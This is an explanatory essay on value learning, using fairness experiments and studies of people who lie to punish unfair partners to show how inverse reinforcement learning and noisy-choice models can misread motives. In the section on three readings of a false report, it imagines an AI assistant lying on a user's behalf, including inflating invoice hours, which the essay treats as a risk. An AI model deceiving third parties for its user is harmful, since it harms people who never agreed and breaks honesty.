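# Learning human values from people who break rules to enforce fairness

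## What do the fairness experiments measure, and how does a machine infer values from behaviour?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or approve of from what they do and say, so that an AI system can act on it. People who break a rule to punish unfairness are a hard case for value learning. Suppose a student in a laboratory receives 20 shekels and may share them with another student, a stranger in a different room. The stranger opens an envelope from the first student and finds 2 shekels. Six dice then appear on a screen for two seconds, and the stranger has to report the number on one of them. The report sets a bonus for the first student, such as 2 shekels for a 1, 6 for a 3 and 12 for a 6. The correct number is 3, but the stranger enters 1, so the first student gets a bonus of 2 shekels instead of 6.

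The false report costs the sender 4 shekels and earns the recipient nothing. Leib, Moran and Shalvi (2019), in *Dishonest helping and harming after (un)fair treatment*, put recipients in this position using a die task borrowed from earlier research. Their design removes the obvious practical reasons for lying. The sender does not know, when dividing the money, what the second part of the experiment will be, and never finds out whether the recipient reported truthfully, so the lie cannot deter anybody or teach the sender a lesson. An AI system that learns from such reports has to decide whether the false report of 1 shows something the person values, a bias, or a slip, and it will behave differently depending on the answer.

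### The four games

Economists study fairness with small games that anonymous strangers play for real money. In *The nature of human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Fischbacher rely on laboratory experiments because an altruistic act in ordinary life nearly always has several possible motives, whereas an experimenter can rule out kinship, future meetings and reputation. Most of the evidence comes from four games.

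In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split, so fear of a refusal cannot explain a generous offer. Each unit given away costs the dictator one unit. The opening case is a dictator game with a second stage added.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. Rejecting 2 units out of 10 therefore costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, and a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Experimenters often collect the responder's decision for every possible offer, which is called the strategy method. In *Multimodal Imaging to Identify Brain Markers of Human Prosocial Behavior*, each responder accepted or rejected every possible split of 1,500 yen, in steps of 100. These decisions provide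 more information about a responder's values than a single choice would, because they include responses to offers the proposer never made.

In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, regardless of who contributed. If four players start with 20 tokens each and the pot doubles, each token contributed returns half a token to every player, so the contributor loses half a token and the other three gain half each. If all four give everything, each ends with 40. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, the free-rider ends with 50 and the rest with 30. In the version with punishment, the players then see what the others gave and can spend their own tokens to destroy someone else's, commonly one for every three destroyed. Nobody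 receives the destroyed tokens, so the group profits only if the target contributes more in later rounds.

Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the unfair act did not affect. In the third-party punishment game, as Fehr and Fischbacher describe it, an allocator holds 100 units, a recipient holds none and an onlooker holds 50. The allocator gives the recipient any amount, and the onlooker can then pay to reduce the allocator's income, again at a rate of one unit for three. If the onlooker spends 10, the allocator loses 30 and the recipient gains nothing. Personal revenge cannot explain this punishment, because the allocator did nothing to the onlooker. Other explanations remain possible, such as inequity aversion, a dislike of being worse off, or better off, than another person. An onlooker with 50 units may punish an allocator who keeps 80 simply because the onlooker dislikes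 having less.

### Punishment with and without a broken rule

Altruistic punishment means paying a cost to reduce the payoff of someone who acted unfairly, with no material gain expected in return. Fehr and Fischbacher use a behavioural rather than psychological definition of altruism, under which an act is altruistic if it costs the actor something and gives others an economic benefit, whatever the actor feels. A responder who rejects a low offer in a rage, and enjoys doing so, has still punished altruistically if the proposer makes fairer offers to other people afterwards. Calling a punishment altruistic therefore doesn't identify the punisher's motive, which is what a value learner is meant to infer.

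Strong reciprocity is the disposition to cooperate with cooperators and punish norm violators even when doing so will never benefit oneself. It contrasts with reciprocal altruism in biology, in which an individual rewards and punishes only when this serves its own long-term interest. According to the review *Punishment*, the theoretical basis for strong reciprocity is a more general preference for fairness, which would make cooperating and punishing two expressions of one value. The term describes only the pattern of behaviour, and whether people actually have this underlying preference is an empirical question.

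In all four games, players can punish without breaking a rule, because the experimenter offers punishment as an option. Rule-breaking enforcement is an act that punishes or corrects unfairness but itself breaks a rule or norm, such as the stranger's false 1. Strictly speaking, the false 1 is not altruistic punishment, because it costs the stranger no money.

*Deception and reciprocity* (Alempaki, Doğan and Saccardo, 2018) uses a task that separates these things. After a dictator game, the recipient sees the roll of a die and sends the dictator a message about it, and the dictator then guesses the number. A correct guess pays each of them 10 tokens. A false message usually leads to a wrong guess, which leaves the dictator with 4 tokens and the recipient with an amount that depends on the version. In the "spiteful" version the recipient gets 9, so the lie costs a token and meets both definitions.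 In the "selfish" version the recipient gets 12, so an observer can't tell whether the lie came from a grievance or a wish for two more tokens. In other versions, the recipient chooses directly between the same two payoffs and doesn't need to lie. Because the money is identical, comparing these with the lying versions isolates the effect of breaking the rule.

An enforcer who lies or takes someone else's property may have an aim that everyone accepts, but the method breaks a norm. Enforcement can also break a norm when the method is unobjectionable, because the enforcer has no authority to punish. Strimling and Eriksson (2014), in *Regulating the regulation*, describe rules about punishment as rules that a punisher must follow to avoid social disapproval. Eriksson, Strimling and Ehn (2013), in *Ubiquity and efficiency of restrictions on informal punishment rights*, focus on the rules about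 who may punish; an informal norm can give that right to one party in a dispute and deny it to everyone else. A passer-by who docks a stranger's wages for shirking breaks such a norm even if the stranger did shirk. Economic games, as *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* notes, lack clear institutional norms that would make punishment legitimate. A player who declines to punish may therefore think the punishment is just but doubt that they have the right to impose it.

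A punisher with proper means and full authority can still pick the wrong target. Antisocial punishment means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In the public goods game, a punisher who takes tokens from a free-rider makes the same move, at the same cost, as one who takes them from the group's most generous member. A learner that recorded only the deductions, not the targets' contributions, would infer that both punishers wanted the same thing.

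### From behaviour to a reward function

A reward function is a numerical score for outcomes or acts that represents what a person wants. Planning starts with a reward function and finds the act that scores best. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that do the reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a driver who regularly goes ten minutes out of the way to avoid a small toll reveals something about how they trade time against money, and an observer could estimate that trade-off from enough trips. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to 1960s work in control theory that assumed the observed behaviour was optimal.

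People are not optimal, so the observer needs an account of how wants turn into acts, mistakes included. That account is the planner: the assumed procedure, with its errors, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. An IRL algorithm, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) puts it, works by inverting such a model. The most common choice goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, or noisy choice:

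P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is that option's score under the person's reward function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options gives the probability. The number β measures how reliably the person picks higher-scoring options. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever its score. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If one of two options scores one point higher than the other, the person picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

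*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled reason for using this formula rather than another curve. It derives the formula by assuming that a person's choices earn enough reward on average, and assuming as little as possible about anything else. The formula is also used well beyond IRL in the narrow sense, including in training language models on human feedback. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, and the formula links those comparisons to an underlying reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard practice treats β as a single fixed number representing how noisy the feedback is overall.

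A learner that sees the false 1 might consider just two reward functions for the recipient. Cutting the stingy sender's bonus scores one point more than reporting truthfully under the "enforcer" function, and one point less under the "truth-teller" function. The learner starts with 50% confidence in each. After one false report, its confidence in "enforcer" rises to 73% if it assumes that β is 1 and above 99% if it assumes that β is 5, but stays at 50% if it assumes that β is 0. The same report is therefore stronger evidence when the learner assumes a higher β. After ten reports, six false and four true, a learner that assumes β = 1 is about 88% confident in "enforcer". A learner that assumes β = 5 is practically certain, although an enforcer that reliable would hardly ever produce such a mixed record.

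The formula can also represent only some kinds of mistake. When β is above zero, the option with the higher score is always more likely to be chosen. If the recipient lies in most of the trials that follow a stingy envelope, a learner that relies on this planner must therefore score lying above honesty. It cannot represent someone who prefers to be honest but lies when angry and later regrets it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* warns of the same danger in general terms, as fitting the reward to artefacts of bias, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference of human values needs richer models of limited rationality. A richer planner could represent such a person, but it is hard to know when to use one, because different pairings of planner and reward function can produce exactly the same behaviour.

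### Three readings of the false report

Suppose the recipient now has an AI assistant that has studied these reports and will file the next ones on the recipient's behalf. Another envelope arrives with 2 shekels in it, and the die again shows 3.

The lie may have expressed an endorsed value, meaning an aim the person still approves of after reflecting on the relevant facts. In that case the assistant should enter 1. It has learned that this person cares more about docking a stingy sender than about reporting accurately, and nothing limits that lesson to dice. The same assistant might overstate the hours on an invoice to a client who had underpaid, believing that this served the person well.

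Alternatively, the lie reflected a bias, a systematic departure from what the person would endorse. The recipient made no money from it, but a bias can serve a person in other ways, such as by venting anger or soothing hurt pride. The sense of injury may itself be biased. A self-serving fairness judgment shifts towards whatever benefits the person holding it, so someone who would happily have kept 18 shekels as the sender may find an envelope with 2 in it outrageous. A natural standard of comparison is the opinion of a spectator, a person who judges or divides other people's money with no stake of their own. On this reading, the assistant enters 3, expects the same bias to return whenever its user feels short-changed, and gives less weight to what the user does at such moments.

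Noise is error that favours no particular aim. It could plausibly occur in this task because the recipient has to report the die nearest to a cross that has just vanished from the screen, and the neighbouring die may well show a 1. If the false report was a misreading of this kind, the assistant enters 3, learns almost nothing about its user's attitude to stingy people, and expects future errors to raise the sender's pay about as often as they lower it.

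Bias and noise thus lead to the same keystroke but to different predictions about future behaviour. A learner that mistakes a bias for noise will predict that the errors cancel out over time, when they will actually continue in the same direction. The most harmful confusion is probably between a bias and a value the user endorses. An assistant that mistakes a bias for a value will keep lying for its user, to people who never agreed to this and in situations the user never considered. The opposite mistake will lead it to override the user's considered judgment and treat this as help.

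The readings can also apply to different parts of a single act. On reflection, a recipient might be glad that the sender lost 4 shekels but sorry to have lied to cause the loss. An assistant that understood this would look for an honest way to cut the sender's pay. The task that Leib and colleagues used has none, because the recipient can affect the sender's pay only through the report. Alempaki and colleagues did offer one in the direct-choice version with the spiteful payoffs, where the recipient can cut the dictator's pay without lying, at a cost of one token.

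## Why do people pay to punish unfairness?

Why people punish is easier to study when the punisher breaks no rule. Economists and psychologists have proposed at least five aims for such punishment, and some of their experiments can distinguish two or three of these.

### Punishing free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round. Each token paid into the common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and the order varied between sessions. In the punishment rounds, each player could give each of the others up to ten punishment points, and every point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first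 two points cost the punisher one token each and later ones cost more, so ten cost 30 tokens in total.

The "Partners" stayed in the same groups for all ten rounds, while the "Strangers" changed groups at random after every round. Even among Partners, the screen listed the other players' contributions in random order, so nobody could track a particular person or build a reputation. Someone who cared only about money would never punish a stranger, and players who expected everyone to be like that would contribute nothing, with or without the punishment option.

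Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, looked very different:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of the Partners gave everything they had, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the final round without punishment.

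People received larger fines the further their contributions fell below the others' average. A Partner who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to wipe out about two-thirds of the round's earnings. People who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and how much more they gave made no significant difference. Punishment was expensive for everyone at first. Strangers earned more with the punishment option than without it only in the last two rounds, and Partners only from the fourth round on.

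Punished players gave more in the next round 89% of the time among Partners and 78% among Strangers. The fines may not have caused these increases. *Punishment* argues that such analyses don't account for what the rest of the group was giving, and a free-rider who sees others contribute a lot may follow their example. In two-player experiments that allow for this, being punished has no additional effect on cheats. There is strong evidence that contributions are higher where people can punish, but much weaker evidence that an individual fine changes how the punished person behaves.

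The two economists ran a second experiment in 2002 in which no player met the same person twice. Cooperation again flourished when players could punish each other and collapsed when they couldn't. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. The economists attributed the punishment to anger. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the working-paper version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had already reported that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and that these emotions grew with the size of the free-rider's shortfall.

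### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A cooperator who fines a free-rider has a personal grievance, having lost money to them. Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment game removes this grievance by making the punisher an onlooker. They ran it with 66 students in 22 groups of three and used the strategy method, so each onlooker responded to every possible transfer.

Roughly 60% of onlookers paid to punish at every transfer below an equal split. If the allocator gave nothing, the average onlooker spent 14 of their 50 units, which cost the allocator 42. For every 10 units that the allocator held back, onlookers took away another 8.4 on average. Keeping 10 more units therefore still left the allocator 1.6 units better off, so the punishment was too light to make selfishness unprofitable. Carpenter and Matthews make the same observation in *Norm Enforcement* and add that it may be an artefact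 of having only one onlooker per allocator.

Victims punish unfairness more heavily than outsiders do. In a further experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher compared recipients who could fine their own allocator with recipients who could fine only the allocator of another pair. For each 10 units held back, the victims spent 4.5 units on punishment and the outsiders about 2. At these rates, an allocator who faced the victim earned the most by splitting the money equally, while one who faced only an outsider earned the most by giving away 10 units out of 100.

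A third experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to send 10 points to the other, and the experimenter triples whatever they send. Both do better if both send than if both keep their points, but each player earns more by keeping, whatever the other does. About 46% of onlookers punished a player who kept the points while the partner sent theirs. Only 21% punished when both players kept their points, and the fines were much smaller. So the onlookers were also reacting to what the partner did. They seem to have applied a conditional rule that players should cooperate with those who cooperate.

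### Strong reciprocity

Strong reciprocity describes this pattern. In *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans*, Gintis, Bowles and colleagues introduce it as a predisposition that is hard to explain by kinship or reciprocal altruism. Its defenders offer an evolutionary explanation. In a group without punishment, selfish newcomers prosper at the expense of cooperators and eventually replace them. If members punish selfishness, the newcomers lose that advantage, so the group stays cooperative and can outcompete others.

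Biologists often reply that our ancestors lived in small groups, where people met again and remembered. On this view, the habit of punishing once benefited the punisher, and it misfires in a laboratory full of strangers. A value learner could do without settling this dispute about how the habit arose, because it needs only the person's present aim. Someone may have a habit that evolved to protect reputations but, when punishing, want only to see a cheat lose money.

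At least some people who punish unfairness do not follow the standard they enforce. If strong reciprocity comes from a single preference for fairness, the people who cooperate should also be the people who punish, but *Punishment* reviews several experiments in which they were not. Weber and colleagues ran a one-round public goods game in which free-riders punished as much as cooperators did. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people's rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game was unrelated to their generosity in other games.

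### Inequity aversion

The best-known rival, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, explains the same behaviour through inequity aversion. For two people, the Fehr–Schmidt utility function is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − γ × (amount by which the other is behind)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The weight α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other player, and γ measures how much they dislike having more. Economists usually write β for the second weight, but β already stands for reliability in the noisy-choice formula. Fehr and Schmidt assume that γ is no larger than α, since most people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. With more than two players, the function averages the gaps over all the other players.

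Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, ran an experiment whose payoffs suit this function well. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. The second player in each pair could take $0.20 from the first, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the second player's money by $0.30. The first player always started with $0.70, so a theft left them with $0.50. Only the second player's starting money varied: $0.10, $0.30 or $0.70.

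When the thief started with $0.70, the theft left the victim with $0.50 and the thief with $0.90. Doing nothing gives the victim a utility of 0.50 − 0.40α. Punishing leaves the victim with $0.40 and the thief with $0.60, for a utility of 0.40 − 0.20α, so it is the better choice if α is above 0.5. When the thief started with $0.30, the theft left both players with $0.50. Doing nothing then gives a utility of 0.50. Punishing leaves the victim with $0.40 and the thief with $0.20, for a utility of 0.40 − 0.20γ, which is below 0.50 for any γ of zero or more. Punishing is also the worse choice when the thief started with $0.10. The function predicts that nobody punishes unless the theft has put the thief ahead. A victim who wanted to retaliate for the loss would punish equally in all three cases, since the loss was always $0.20.

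The results favoured inequity aversion. Theft increased punishment when it left the thief richer than the victim, but made no detectable difference in the other two cases. Raihani and McAuliffe conclude that people are sensitive to inequality rather than to losses when they decide whether to punish.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The 280 potential punishers were spread over six conditions, fewer than 50 in each on average, so the experiment could have missed a modest desire for revenge. The thefts also differed in their effect on inequality. A player with $0.30 who takes $0.20 from someone with $0.70 makes the two of them equal, which many victims may have thought fair enough, whereas a player who already has $0.70 creates an inequality by stealing. An onlooker who did not mind having less than others, and cared only about whether the theft was justified, might well have punished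 in the same pattern. The experiment is evidence against the idea that victims punish simply to retaliate for their losses, but it does not establish that they were protecting their own position rather than a standard of fairness.

Across the conditions, 24.4% of the first players punished a thief, but 11.7% punished a partner who had taken nothing. The second figure is hard to explain with any theory about why people punish cheats. Partners who had taken nothing were never ahead, so the Fehr–Schmidt function gives no reason to punish them. Some of the players who punished them may have misunderstood the task or clicked carelessly, and others may have enjoyed extending their lead.

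Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma contains another case that the function cannot explain. When both players kept their points, they had 25 each and the onlooker had 40. The onlooker was already ahead, and each point spent on a fine widened the gap with the fined player by 2, yet 21% of onlookers punished.

### Envy

Envy, the dislike of being behind that α measures, is a particular problfor experiments on third parties. In the standard game, a stingy allocator ends up richer than the onlooker, and each unit the onlooker spends on punishment takes three from the allocator, which narrows the gap. An onlooker who resented the allocator's wealth and didn't care about the recipient would therefore look the same as an altruistic punisher.

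Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015), in *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?*, cite an experiment in which onlookers stopped punishing unfair players altogether once this and several other problems of method were controlled for. They then tested whether the same would happen with dishonesty. Earlier work had found that onlookers punish liars, but its design was open to similar doubts. In their stricter design, onlookers still paid to punish dishonest players.

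So envy may explain much of the punishment of unfair allocators, but it can't explain all third-party punishment. The result also means that someone who lies to dock an unfair person's pay commits an offence that uninvolved people will pay to punish.

### Revenge and deterrence

People might punish an offender for revenge, to make them suffer, or for deterrence, to change how they behave in future. An experimenter can separate these motives by hiding the punishment, because a fine that the offender never learns about can satisfy a desire for revenge but cannot deter them.

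*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports one such experiment. One player entrusted money to another, who could return none, a quarter or half of it. A third player then decided whether to pay to fine the second, and the fine was either open or hidden. Even when the fine was hidden, third players were more likely to punish those who had returned too little, though the evidence that they also spent more on punishing them was borderline (p = 0.052). Open fines were more frequent and larger than hidden ones. The hidden fines suggest that some people want offenders to suffer whether or not it does any good, while the difference between hidden and open fines suggests that many also want offenders to understand the message behind the punishment. They may want this for its own sake, and not strictly for deterrence.

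In the one-shot games, deterrence can't benefit the punisher. Elster (2005) points out that if A punishes B for cheating and B then behaves better in a later game, whoever plays B next benefits. A punisher who knows this and punishes anyway comes close to being altruistic in the everyday sense.

People also go on punishing when it plainly isn't working. *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains why this might be useful. It models a repeated game in which a thief chooses whether to steal, a victim chooses whether to retaliate, and both can learn from experience. Retaliating leaves the victim worse off immediately, whereas any reduction in theft comes later. A thief who keeps stealing through the first few punishments can therefore teach the victim to stop retaliating, and then steal freely. If the victim retaliates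 every time, whatever the results, the thief can only learn that stealing leads to punishment. Evolution would tend to favour flexible thieves and stubborn victims. In the paper's experiments, people in the role of victim were indeed slower to give up punishing than people in the role of thief were to give up stealing.

If this is right, deterrence explains why people have the urge to retaliate, but it isn't their goal when they act on that urge. A learner that watched someone fine an incorrigible thief twenty times would be wrong to infer that the person mistakenly expects the twenty-first fine to work. It might also be wrong to infer that the person, on reflection, is happy to keep paying to punish the thief.

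### Signalling trustworthiness

People who punish unfairness can also benefit from being seen doing it. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, model people who must choose a partner without knowing whether that partner is trustworthy or exploitative. Some people have more to lose than others by punishing selfishness. They argue that trustworthy people more often have little to lose, partly because they have more allies to protect them from retaliation. If so, seeing someone punish selfishness is evidence that the person is trustworthy.

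How strong the evidence must be depends on the expected loss from exploitative partners compared with the expected gain from trustworthy ones. If the loss is twice the gain for a partner picked at random, it makes sense to accept a punisher only if trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as exploitative ones to lose little by punishing. If a better signal exists, observers should rely on it instead, and people should punish less.

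The experiment confirmed this. Some players could punish a selfish stranger, and then a second person who had seen what they did decided how much money to entrust to them. Those who had punished received 16 percentage points more of the available money than those who hadn't, and returned 8 points more. When players could also signal their trustworthiness by helping a stranger, the share who punished fell from 41% to 30%. The extra trust that punishers received shrank to 4 points, and they were no longer any more trustworthy than the rest. Helping was nearly as strong a signal when people could also punish as when they couldn't.

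So roughly a quarter of the punishment disappeared once people had another way to look good. The 30% of people who still punished may have had a different motive or thought that doing both would make them look better. According to Ozaki and Ihara (2025), the idea that punishers earn a reputation for trustworthiness is still understudied.

### Punishing the generous

In the studies described so far, the people punished had mostly done something wrong. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the public goods game in 16 cities and found that this pattern depends heavily on the city. In some cities, such as Boston, players punished almost only those who gave less than they did. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, players also spent heavily on punishing people who gave as much as they did or more. In some cities, this antisocial punishment was strong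 enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment usually produces. It was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, meaning that people were more willing to excuse things like tax evasion.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that antisocial punishment could be a cause of low cooperation in those societies rather than a result of it. When its experimenters varied the share of cooperators directly, antisocial punishment rose as cooperation became more common. Punishment and its effects also depend on the structure of the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015), a study in Southern Europe, again found that antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, players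 punished much less and the sanctions raised contributions substantially.

Even in Zurich, a small share of the fines went to people who had given more than average. Fehr and Gächter collected possible reasons in a questionnaire after the experiment. Some fines were errors, and because players could punish but not reward, every error showed up as a punishment. Very generous players sometimes thought that even an above-average contribution was too low. Others wanted to earn more than their neighbours. Some free-riders expected cooperators to fine them, so they fined the cooperators first. Others took revenge for fines in an earlier round without knowing who had imposed them.

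The price of punishment in that experiment may have encouraged competitive punishment, as *Punishment* notes of all designs in which a fine removes a percentage of the target's income. If three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives none, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Two points of punishment cost 2 tokens and remove 8.8 tokens from the free-rider, but only 4.8 from a cooperator. Someone who just wanted to get ahead of the others would therefore find the free-rider the better target, and would look like they were enforcing fairness.

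### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

In *Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that people punish in these experiments but doubts that such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. He finds little sign in the ethnographic record of small societies that individuals sacrifice much to punish wrongdoers. People gossip about offenders, ridicule them and avoid them, or they act together so that no one person loses much. *Punishment* adds that people in real conflicts can withhold help, leave, or compensate the victim. Laboratory participants can often only punish or do nothing, and may punish because they have no other way to object. Most experiments also force participants to watch the unfairness. Asia Research News' *Rethinking altruistic punishment* describes newer work based on the observation that people often prefer to avoid unfair situations.

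Defenders of the experiments have a good answer to part of this, which is that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. In Fehr and Gächter's Partner groups, most of the punishment came in the early rounds and declined as contributions rose, so someone who saw only round ten would have seen a cooperative group and hardly any fines. People also punish in the field. Mathew and Boyd found that the Turkana, East African herders without a central government, beat and fine warriors who desert during cattle raids. Fehr and Gächter recall the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought with queue-jumpers they would probably never see again, and one queue-jumper was shot dead.

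The Turkana case only partly answers Guala's objection, because the community decides on the sanction and shares the burden of imposing it. He seems right that people rarely punish alone and at real loss to themselves, but this does less to undermine the claim that they have the motive. For a value learner, the objection matters mainly for the choice of data, because a system trained on games where punishing is the only form of protest will overestimate how much people want to punish.

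### One act, several aims

Suppose a learner has watched one person pay to fine a stranger who cheated someone else. The fine fits every aim discussed above except revenge for a personal loss, and even revenge is possible if the person identifies with the victim. The aims come apart when circumstances change. In their pure forms they predict roughly the following:

| Aim | The offender will never learn of the fine | The offender is poorer than the punisher | The punisher can help the victim instead |
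|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce a fairness norm | Punishes | Punishes | May do either |
| Avoid being behind | Punishes if behind | Does not punish | Still punishes if behind |
| Revenge | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| Deterrence | Does not punish, unless others will hear of it | Punishes | Punishes if the offence could recur |
| Look trustworthy | Punishes only if others are watching | Punishes if others are watching | Helps |

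An assistant that mistook its user's envy for a concern with fairness would punish poor cheats the user doesn't care about. If it mistook a wish for a good reputation for a wish to punish, it would impose fines in secret, where they are of no use to the user. More observations of the original situation will not correct either mistake, because all five aims predict the same behaviour there. The assistant needs to see different circumstances, like those the experimenters constructed.

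A system that learns values from punishment also needs to account for differences between people. In Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison of victims and outsiders, 26% of the victims never punished and 39% punished only transfers below an equal split. Another 20% punished low transfers most but also punished some allocators who gave away more than half. A reward function fitted to the average behavior of these people would describe a mild, slightly erratic punisher, and few participants behaved that way.

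## Do people break rules to enforce fairness?

Few experiments test whether people will lie to punish unfairness, and most of those also let the liar profit, so it is hard to tell greed from a sense of justice. The cleanest evidence comes from Leib and colleagues, who ran three experiments in which a lie could change only the other person's pay.

### Lying with nothing to gain

The first experiment took place online with 1,282 pairs. A dictator either kept 30 cents or split it equally with the recipient. The recipient then tossed a coin in private and reported the result. Heads gave the dictator 8 more cents and tails gave 2. Another 200 people reported a toss for a stranger without playing the dictator game first.

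Nobody could tell whether a particular report was true, but honest reports should be about 50% heads. With no prior game, 63.0% of people reported heads, so quite a few lied to get a stranger an extra 6 cents. After an equal split, 62.1% reported heads. Among recipients whose dictator had kept everything, 52.6% reported heads, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

If nobody lied to harm someone else, 63% heads means that about a quarter of the people who saw tails reported heads. The same calculation gives about 5% after an unfair split, so unfair treatment made people's reports more accurate on average. Someone who reacts to unfairness by no longer lying on another person's behalf hasn't broken a rule.

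An average near 50% can also occur when the lies of two groups cancel out. The second experiment could detect such groups because it used the die task, in which the correct answer is the number on the die nearest to where a cross had appeared. Recipients in an Israeli laboratory did this 196 times each, and one randomly chosen trial set the dictator's bonus. In 96 of the trials, the correct answer was 3 and the die beside it showed 1, 2, 4 or 5. An honest person who misreads the screen should err upwards about as often as downwards. Leib and colleagues therefore counted people as harmers if significantly more than half of their wrong answers were too low, and as helpers if significantly more than half were too high.

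Of the 41 recipients who got less than half of the dictator's 20 shekels, 10 lied to cut the dictator's pay (harmers), 15 lied to raise it (helpers) and 16 showed no consistent direction. Of the 33 who got half or more, none were harmers and 24 were helpers. A learner that took any dishonesty after an unfair split as a sign of a grievance would therefore misread 15 of the 25 liars who got less than half.

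The harmers reported being much angrier than the other recipients who got an unfair share. They averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale of how far anger had driven their behaviour, against 1.4 for the others. They also reported more disappointment and less gratitude. But they answered these questions after the task, and Leib and colleagues point out that some may have claimed to be angry to excuse what they had already done.

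### When nobody chose the split

In the third experiment, 200 recipients found either 2 or 10 shekels in an envelope. An online dictator had chosen the amount for half of them, and a random device had chosen it for the other half. Either way, the counterpart got the rest of the 20 shekels. If people lie for revenge, or to enforce a rule about how to treat others, they should not lie when the counterpart got more by chance.

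Leib and colleagues predicted this before collecting the data, but the prediction failed. Twelve of the 119 recipients with 2 shekels were harmers, and none of the 81 with 10 shekels were. Whether a person or a device had set the amount made no detectable difference to the lies, the anger behind them or how unfair the amount seemed to recipients. A statistical model that used only the amount fitted the data about 13 times better than one that also included who or what had set it.

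Leib and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to a bad outcome rather than retaliating against a person. That fits inequity aversion better than revenge. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, every shekel taken from a richer counterpart narrows the gap, whether or not the counterpart is to blame. Liars also lose no money by lying, so anyone who minded being behind at all would lie every time unless something else held them back. Since about nine in ten recipients did not consistently lie to harm, most people either don't mind being behind in this setting or dislike lying or hurting others more than they dislike being behind.

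The result is weak evidence against revenge because so few people lied to harm. Even if 8 of the 12 who did had faced a dictator and only 4 had faced the device, a standard test would not have found a reliable difference (p ≈ 0.2). The 13-to-1 figure is about the average direction of everyone's errors, and most of these people weren't harming anybody. Earlier experiments with honest forms of punishment did find that intentions matter. Leib and colleagues suggest that lying may be different, because a feeling of unfairness may be reason enough for people who are prepared to lie, and learning that the unfairness was deliberate won't persuade the rest.

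*Social status mediates the propagation of unfairness* gives another reason to doubt that these reactions are always enforcement. In its experiment, people received an unfair or equal split of money from one partner and then divided money with a new one. After an unfair split, they were more likely to give less to new partners of lower rank. People who have just lost out may respond by treating someone else unfairly, even if that person did nothing to them.

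### Lying that also pays

Outside the laboratory, people who break a rule in response to unfairness often gain money by doing so. Leib and colleagues give the example of an employee who misses an expected promotion and then claims more mileage than they drove. Galeotti, Kline and Orsini (2017) studied a laboratory version of this in *When Foul Play Seems Fair*.

The participants were 164 students at Stony Brook University, who began with a dull job, counting the letters e and c in 15 lines of German. Those who scored above the median were classified as high performers and the rest as low performers. Each student then learned what they and a partner would earn for the job. One of the two, the custodian, took charge of a $15 account that belonged to the other, the owner.

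The custodian saw 25 signals, one at a time, each equally likely to be red or green. Green meant that the custodian should move $0.60 from the owner's account to their own, and red meant that they should move nothing. The owner never saw the signals, and only the custodian's reports determined the transfers, so reporting a red signal as green earned the custodian $0.60 and cost the owner the same amount. The experimenters recorded every signal and could count the lies, but they did not know who the custodians were.

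There were four pay schemes for the counting job:

| Pay scheme | Who was in the pair | Pay for the job | Custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and equitable | Two people of the same performance level | The same for both | 24 |
| Equal and inequitable | High-performing custodian, low-performing owner | The same for both | 24 |
| Unequal and equitable | High-performing custodian, low-performing owner | Custodian $10, owner $3 | 17 |
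| Unequal and inequitable | High-performing custodian, low-performing owner | Custodian $3, owner $10 | 17 |

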